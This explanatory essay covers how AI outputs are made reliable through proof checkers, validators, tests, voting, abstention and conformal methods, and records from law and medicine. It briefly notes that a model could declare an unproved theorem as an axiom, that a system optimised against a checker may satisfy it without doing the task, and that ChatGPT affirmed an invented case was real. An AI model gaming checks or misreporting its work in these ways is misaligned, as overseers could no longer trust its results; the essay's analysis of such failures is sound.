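Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but anyone can add more. A model that could not prove a theorem could declare it as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, so a person who checks them can easily catch this.

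*The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes such proofs, checked 26 Lean files using the questions that Xena Project recommends, including whether the statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles and which axioms it uses. Six kernels accepted all the files. But two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, eight theorems used an axiom that the site's pages did not list, and thirteen claims on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The reasoning in the proofs was sound, and all the faults were in how people had described or maintained them.

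The kernel is also a computer program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. This allowed a user to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

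Nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer, had accepted the proof too, but through an unrelated bug in a week-old version that its developers had already fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He did not know of any case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But de Moura reports that an OpenAI system then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Two checkers are therefore better than one, although a capable AI can search for a weakness in each.

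Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and trusting it requires trusting the official kernel, which checked it. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors, so the developers made another version in a different programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge published in November. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

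### An answer that anyone can recompute

A check can be sound without a proof assistant. Much of the internet's security relies on elliptic curves, which are equations with particular numbers. For a standard adopted in 2000, the US National Security Agency supplied "seeds", strings of 160 bits from which anyone can calculate some of those numbers. The agency did not say where the seeds came from, and some people worried that it had searched for seeds that gave weak curves.

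Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best story until then, based on an agency employee's recollections, that the seeds were scrambled forms of a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anyone could test a guess by scrambling a sentence and comparing the result with a published seed. The check was perfect, but no guess passed it because people were trying sentences.

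Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the finding (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The program starts the generator with a time from 1997 or 1998, produces 20 bytes, and tries them as a seed. If they do not give a valid curve, it takes the next 20.

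A match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and even with thousands of candidate seeds from each second, the chance of matching a particular 160-bit string by accident is less than one in 10³⁰, so Valsorda did not have to trust Claude or know how it had found the answer.

The recomputation shows where the published seeds came from, but not why somebody chose those seeds. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that excluded the rest.

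### Plans, validators and self-checking

Planning was an early test of generate-and-check with language models. In Blocks World, a standard puzzle, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program called a validator can simulate a proposed plan and report the first move that breaks a rule, such as lifting a block with another on top of it.

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati gave GPT-4 100 of these puzzles. It solved 40 on its own and 88 when a validator reported its mistakes and it could try again. When GPT-4 had to check its own plans instead, it solved 55, and it approved 38 of 45 invalid plans.

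*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) concludes that language models should suggest plans and leave the checking to other programs. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a validator, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocks World puzzles. It solved about 10% when the researchers replaced the puzzle's familiar words with unrelated ones. The validator was equally sound in both versions, so it accepted no invalid plans in either. The solve rate fell because GPT-4 proposed far fewer valid plans once it could not recognise the puzzle.

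These figures are of historical interest, since models that prove decades-old conjectures are much better at finding mistakes than GPT-4 was. But the newer models still miss some. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify its First Proof answers in February, and later had to abandon one it had believed correct. Leech and colleagues count 14 manuscripts in the October release that needed repairs within four days, besides the three that OpenAI withdrew. That is 17 of 722, or 2.4%, and mathematicians may find more faulty manuscripts as they read the rest.

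Self-checking is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with factoring, and least useful when the same misunderstanding affects both steps. A model that misreads a contract's definition of "business day" when calculating a deadline will probably misread it again when checking the result, and voting among several of its answers might not help. A proof checker or validator does not share the model's tendencies to make particular mistakes.

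### Code that passes its tests

Most checkers are less strict than Lean. Programmers usually check code by running it on a set of tests, each with an input and the expected output. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and they seldom measure whether another programmer could read the code or change it later.

In 2025 METR compared the two standards by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the projects to accept. It lacked documentation or adequate tests for its new features, or it broke the projects' style rules. In a later study, METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review code from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The code had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, but the maintainers would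 have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work.

Neither study let the agents revise their code in response to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would. Newer models may also do better. But the gap comes partly from what the tests measure. A style rule that no test covers cannot affect the score, however good the model is. A system optimised against a checker may also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task.

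As with the doctor's laboratory test, a weak checker's approval means less when the model is rarely right. Let p be the share of the model's attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right attempt, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the checker accepts one in every thousand wrong answers. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 99% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only about half the accepted answers are right. On a task with no right answer, such as the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, a system that keeps trying until an answer passes will eventually return a wrong one.

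More tests reduce f but rarely bring it to zero. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may use what in a computer system. De Moura reports that its developers run about 100 million random tests every night, comparing the working program with a model of it written in Lean. If a night's tests find no disagreement, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 3 in 100 million such random inputs cause one. But an attacker could look for those inputs rather than choose at random.

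A proof can cover every input at once. In another talk, *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input. What counts as correct still depends on the specification. If the specification required only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

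A hospital that uses a language model to fill in forms from radiology reports can check that each date exists, that each measurement is possible, and that each number on the form appears in the report. A legal research tool can confirm that a case it cites is real. These checks cannot establish whether the radiologist meant to rule out heart strain, or whether the case supports the lawyer's argument. A program that checked those things would have to read the documents as well as the model does, and the hospital would then need a way to check that program.

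### Where the understanding lies

In a system built around Lean, the kernel is the part that people trust most and the part that most resembles the man in Searle's Chinese room. The reliability of the whole system depends on the kernel, even though it has no understanding of what a prime number is.

People who use the system may not understand the proofs either. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof had left him with "some small lingering doubts". De Moura recalls that the team that did the work verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding it". Gasstationmanager, who is not a specialist in machine learning theory, used AI to formalise theorems that go beyond their own knowledge of the field.

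The person who approves the statement still needs to understand it. As a reader commented on Computational Complexity, "unless you know lean, you don’t know what you have formalized". Someone has to notice that 0 is a natural number in Lean, or that a definition meant for one group covers all of them. Mathematicians did much of this work years before the model existed, when they wrote and checked the definitions in Mathlib. The calculator's engineers did similar work.

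The model's contribution is to make the search for a proof feasible. A program that tried every string of symbols would eventually find any proof that exists, and with a sound checker its answers would be just as reliable. But even for a proof of 200 characters, that search would be as infeasible as building Block's table. A model that finds a proof of many pages with a few hours' computing must have some way of telling which steps are promising. Someone with an ability-based account could reasonably call this understanding, while someone with a model-based account would want to know what is inside the network. The accepted proofs are reliable whichever account is right, but the model's chance of finding a proof for the next problem might depend on whether it has understanding.

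A proof checker cannot assess whether a result is worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but cannot detect that this is uninteresting. A journal's referees have to judge that themselves, just as a hospital has to decide which facts about a patient belong on the form.

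## Reliability through small steps, voting and abstention

When a task has no exact checker, engineers can still divide it into small steps, ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, or have the system give no answer when an error is likely.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined small steps with repeated questions to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and they allowed no mistakes. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

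The system makes a separate call to the model for every move, giving it the puzzle's rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model outputs a move and the resulting position, which software passes to the next call. The calls omit the model's earlier reasoning, so no long transcript builds up to cause errors.

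For each move, the system keeps sampling replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly, which is practical for one move but not for a long sequence. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct.

The system also discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In one overlong reply, the model treated a disk underneath the smallest one as free to move, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. Meyerson and colleagues at first used software to repair badly formatted replies, but they found that these replies often contained faulty reasoning too. The format rules also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared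 twice, which gave the system a modest external check.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same. This is the worst case for voting, because a wrong answer is less likely to get the most votes when the errors are split among several answers.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) p^w. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever w is. The wrong answer is therefore ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely to win as the right one, and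 the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the task has s steps and every one must be right, the chance of completing it is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With s = 1,048,575 steps and a per-step accuracy of p = 0.999, a run without voting (k = 1) has less than a 1 in 10^455 chance of success. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. If p is 0.99, a lead of three gives a 34% chance and a lead of four gives 99%.

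Voting requires few extra replies. When p is 0.99, the system needs about 4.1 replies per move on average to reach a lead of four. At that p, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on samples of moves, and calculated that gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three for a 95% chance of finishing. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per move but would have cost more for the whole run.

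### What the formula assumes

The right answer has to be the most likely one at every step. If the model gets a move right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. More voting makes the result worse in this case. If the model is right 60% of the time at a single step, a lead of three still picks the right answer there only 77% of the time, so the whole run can succeed at most 77% of the time.

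Errors also have to be largely independent, so that a mistake in one reply does not make the same mistake likely in the next. Of the two imaginary models that averaged 90% on a benchmark, the one with a 10% chance of failing each task would reach 99.9% with a lead of three votes, while the one that always failed the same tasks would stay at 90%.

Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves to look for shared errors. The two runs had no errors in common, as expected if errors are independent. But the sample covered only about 1% of all the moves, so it could easily have missed a handful of unusually hard ones.

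Some moves in the full run were more difficult than others. If all had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers counted overlong replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies reduced the number of such moves, which helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

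One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In every wrong reply, the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Some of these replies had disk 13 at the start of the new list and others had it at the end, so the system counted them as different answers. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples, but it was easier for it to win because the wrong votes were split.

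### Execution without insight

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, to separate execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (finding one). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model understands the Towers of Hanoi. In each call, the model only has to apply a two-part rule to one position, much as Searle's man in the room applies his rules to one batch of symbols. Finding the rule required a grasp of the whole puzzle, and people had already done that.

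In most work, nobody has such a rule. In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, Kar and Kumar (2025) object that the method assumes people know the right step boundaries in advance, which is unrealistic when a workflow is irregular. For example, a call given only one clause of a contract may lack the definition that clause depends on.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide multiplication problems themselves. They used some model calls to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others to vote on the proposals, and others to solve the parts. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied all the pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. However, there are well-known ways to divide multiplication problems, and anyone can check the results with a calculator.

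### Steps that stay hard

Pushkin and Abbé tested solving one move at a time on their puzzle with two rows of draughts pieces, where errors cluster in a few positions. With 11 pieces on each side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and in 76% when the chosen move needed a lead of three votes. With 12 pieces, voting raised its success only from 0% to 16%, and with 13 it failed every run with or without voting. The model was usually wrong in the hardest positions, and it tended to make the same mistake each time.

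In most of the mistakes, the model chose a legal move but then wrote the new position incorrectly, typically by leaving one piece out of a long row of the same colour. GPT-5.2 tended to add a piece instead.

Pushkin and Abbé give the model more context when its answers disagree. In their method, LEAD, the model first gives the next move several times, and the move is accepted if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move already accepted, then takes a majority vote on the current move among the remaining sequences. In one hard position with 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there but every time when it started two moves earlier.

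With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of runs with 12 pieces and 76% with 13, but it used four to five times as many tokens as with ordinary voting. LEAD still fails if every first-stage reply gives the same wrong move. This happened often with GPT-5.2 and 17 pieces, so the researchers had to increase the number of first-stage votes to 70.

A simpler remedy might also have worked. The ordinary voting in this comparison did not include the format rules that Meyerson and colleagues used. A similar rule for draughts would count the pieces and reject any position with one too many or too few, which would catch the most common mistakes. Better still, ordinary software could update the board, so that the model only had to choose the move. Both remedies require someone to notice what kind of mistake the model makes.

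### Agreement on wrong answers

Voting is much less dependable when the model has to know or judge something. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who put graduate-level science questions to three OpenAI models 50 times each. One was gpt-4.1-mini, the model that moved the disks without error. When at least 80% of its direct answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% to 43% of the time, depending on the experiment. When participants asked it to reason step by step, the figure was 28%. For the larger gpt-4.1, it was 48%.

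These were multiple-choice questions, and some of the agreement came from the order of the options. On 48 of them, shuffling the options cut the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answers from 50% to 29%, though both figures are rough with so few questions. Some of the answer keys may also have been wrong. Newer models do far better on questions of this kind, so the error rates are out of date. Agreement among fifty samples from one model still calls for caution, because it shows what that model tends to answer, and a model can repeat a misconception as consistently as a correct answer.

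Using several different models may improve reliability, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with different positions. On questions of fact, though, models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the errors of human forecasters usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

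A vote among models can be worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model got 90.5% right, but the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes did not show which one.

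That last figure is the most any selection method could have achieved. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general rule that if all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated how often all the models fail together.

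Disagreement is still a useful warning, even if agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. In every group of results Ding examined, answers with more agreement were right more often.

### Declining to answer

A system can use such a warning to abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. The simplest rule is to give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers that score below a threshold. The score might be the share of samples that match the answer, the probability the model assigns to it, or a confidence estimate that the model generates as text.

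If the scores are calibrated, answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Abstention can work without calibration. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), it is enough that answers with lower scores are wrong at least as often as answers with higher ones. A stricter threshold then cannot raise the error rate among the remaining answers. For example, a model whose scores are all 0.2 too high still ranks its answers correctly.

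Voting can also be combined with abstention. A system could have stopped at move 10,241 after ten votes and asked for help. *BARS* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which has a fixed budget of samples and answers, stops early or refuses. But the rule tries to identify the model's most frequent answer, so it cannot protect a user when that answer is wrong.

Conformal methods use cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, a guarantee that a guessed threshold lacks. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this to answers with several claims, removing the doubtful ones and keeping the rest. Their system could also make a claim less specific, for example by saying that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky instead of naming a farm.

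Suppose a hospital has a model summarise 99 old reports and give each claim a confidence score, and a radiologist checks every claim. In one summary, four claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and the one that scores 0.60 is wrong. Keeping only claims that score above 0.60 leaves no errors, so 0.60 is the safe threshold for that summary. The hospital finds the safe threshold for each of the 99 summaries and takes the 90th lowest, say 0.70. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores 0.70 or less.

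A new summary also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new report is like the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places it is no higher than 0.70, so there is at least a 90% chance that the shortened summary contains no errors. In general, for n old cases and a permitted error rate of α, the hospital uses the threshold whose place in the order is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

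This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its scores are good. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the system has to delete more of the summary. An empty summary counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4, the share of answers without errors rose from about 30% to 80% on one set of factual questions, from 78% to 93% on another, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The answers kept most of their claims.

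### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. If a second hospital starts to send reports with different wording, this condition may fail without the method detecting it, so the generality problem remains.

The 90% is also an average over all the summaries, so a doctor reading an unusually complicated report cannot assume that its summary has a 90% chance of being correct.

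Methods also differ in which error rate they control. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 80 wrong. Its error rate is 8% over all the questions and 40% over those it answered. Some conformal methods limit only the first rate. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the second is more useful, since a user can see whether the system has answered. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that controls the second rate.

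Finally, the guarantee depends on how accurately the old answers were judged. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that turn a question into a database query. Developers usually judge a query by running it on one sample database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. For example, a query for all patients and one for all adult patients give the same list if the sample contains no children.

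Liu and colleagues set a threshold that should have limited wrong answers to 10% of all questions. Two database experts found wrong answers to 20.0% of questions for one model and 17.2% for the other. A stricter test, which ran each query on several databases, still accepted some answers that the experts judged wrong. It also rejected many that they did not judge wrong, partly because some of the reference queries were faulty. A hospital would have a similar difficulty with treatment responses in cancer reports, because human coders often disagreed on them and any guarantee would be relative to the coder who had marked the old cases.

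### The cost of a higher standard

A stricter standard leaves the system with fewer answers to give. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower limit on how many cases a system must withhold. If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the user will accept errors in at most a share α of the answers given, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this comes to about 5.3% of cases for a 5% standard and 9.1% for a 1% standard.

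These figures assume a perfect score, one that flags only wrong answers. Real scores also flag some right ones. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 was wrong on 52% of the science questions. Withholding the 23% of cases with less than 80% agreement would have lowered the error rate on the rest only to 48%. If a score carries no information about correctness, the error rate is the same at every threshold, and a model that doesn't already meet a standard can meet it only by answering nothing.

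The conformal method also needs more old cases to meet a higher standard, at least 99 for a 99% guarantee and at least 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. With exactly 99 cases and a 99% standard, the hospital must use the highest of the 99 safe thresholds, so one confidently stated error in one old summary could make the system delete nearly everything.

The withheld cases still need an answer. If a department receives 1,000 reports a week and the system withholds 300, someone has to read those 300. If the confidence score is good, those reports will include most of the difficult ones.

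## Records of use in law, medicine and customer service

People handle the cases that a system does not answer, and in many workplaces they also have to check the answers it gives. People in law, medicine and customer service have worked this way long enough to leave records of what happened.

### Legal research with retrieved documents

A legal question can depend on one obscure case. A model may have seen that case only once in its training data, or never, so if it answers from memory it is likely to invent something. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a database for documents that look relevant and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to taking an open-book exam. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the software looks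 up the case and gives its record to the model, which only has to copy the year.

Retrieval makes answering that question as narrow a task as copying a value from a radiology report. Most legal research is broader, because the user can ask anything, several documents may bear on the answer, and sometimes no document settles it. Companies nevertheless made strong claims for retrieval. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

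In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested this claim and others like it by putting 202 questions to three commercial tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 concerned law that differs between places or had changed, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. They counted refusals and answers without proper sources as incomplete.

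| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Across all the questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time. It searched only articles by its owner's lawyers, which didn't cover many of the questions.

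Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* for the view that a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building might be unenforceable. The trial court had said so, but the cited opinion came from the appeal court, which reversed that ruling. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its customers' rights as the opinion of the court that had quoted it. A judgment sets out arguments and rulings that it goes on to reject, so lawyers keep track of whose view each passage gives. The tool seems not to have made this distinction. Search has a similar weakness, because a case that a higher court has overruled still reads like good law. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

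Software that checked whether each cited case exists would have passed all of these answers. After the test, LexisNexis restated its promise to cover only linked citations, a promise it could keep even if its tool misdescribed every case it linked to. As with formal proofs, somebody has to compare what the checker tests with what the user wanted.

The percentages are too old to describe the tools now on sale. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly. The questions were also meant to probe for weaknesses, so a law firm's ordinary questions might have produced fewer errors even in 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range as evidence that retrieval tools hallucinate, and gives a 2026 federal appeals decision as a further example. A firm that wants a current figure would have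 to test the tools on its own questions and have a lawyer read the cited cases.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep finding invented cases in legal filings, even though these are much easier to catch than misdescribed ones. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in about a minute. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had asked whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

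The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such cases. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the list had 149 entries in early June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, reports that the list had 2,184 entries by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. The list grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025, and by about five a day from then until October 2026.

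These figures do not give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which it left the matter open. It omits fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with the help of AI, so the count could rise because more people use the tools, courts look harder, or Charlotin hears of more cases, even if each filing is less likely to contain a fake.

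But the list does show that a quick and nearly perfect check can fail to protect anyone if people are free to skip it. People who skip it usually go unpunished. Suppose that one citation in 200 is invented and a brief contains 20. A lawyer who checks every citation will find no invented ones in about nine briefs out of ten, but a firm that files 30 such briefs without checking has a 95% chance of filing at least one. Skipping the check saves the lawyer 20 minutes per brief, while the client, the opponent and the judge bear much of the harm when an invented citation gets through.

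Invented citations look real because they have plausible names, courts and page numbers. In a person's work, those details would be a sign that the writer had seen the case. Some users may believe that the tool has already looked the cases up. People who represent themselves may not have access to a legal database or know that they need one.

UNC Law Library reports that one US state has changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". A court's filing system could check that they exist by looking up each citation and refusing any brief with one it can't find. This check would be automatic, like Lean's rejection of a faulty proof, so lawyers couldn't skip it. Checking that the authorities are accurately cited requires someone to read the cases. Magesh and colleagues point out that long answers take much longer to verify,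 because a reader has to check each statement separately. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, twice as many as Ask Practical Law AI's. If a lawyer has to read everything behind an answer, the tool may save little time.

### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, treat everything from coughs to chronic disease. In early 2025 it tried having a language model check the clinicians' decisions, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

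*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult. Whenever a clinician completed part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, software sent the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o with local guidelines and examples. The model returned green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician could open or ignore, or red for a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing but did not have to follow.

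Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians checked the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

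Those are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the study reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 34% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The clinics became safer by the physicians' standard, but a large share of visits still had errors.

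When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement tends to obscure differences between groups, so it probably didn't create the improvement. A bigger worry is that the physicians saw only the records. A tool that flags missing details will lead to fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in history-taking may be better note-taking.

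Patients' own reports were inconclusive on this point. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the call. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent replication would be useful. Even so, the random assignment and blinded physicians make the study much stronger evidence than most companies publish.

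The model's alerts did little at first. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings and found that most were sound. It then sped up the software, because slow responses had been arriving after clinicians had moved on, and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 13% afterwards. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the gain came from changes to the rest of the system.

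The colours were informative, but green did not reliably mean that the diagnosis was correct. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended in red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green.

Penda had an even simpler system before it used any language model. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its records software to remind clinicians of the national guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, these reminders and other efforts to improve care raised adherence to the guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The trees did not understand the conditions, and they covered only those someone had written them for. Penda turned to a language model because its clinicians see many others.

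### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, a job the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) narrows the task to 192 drugs, which exclude controlled substances such as opioids. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose.

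A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. Software matches the name and checks the prescription against a national database. If the database has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

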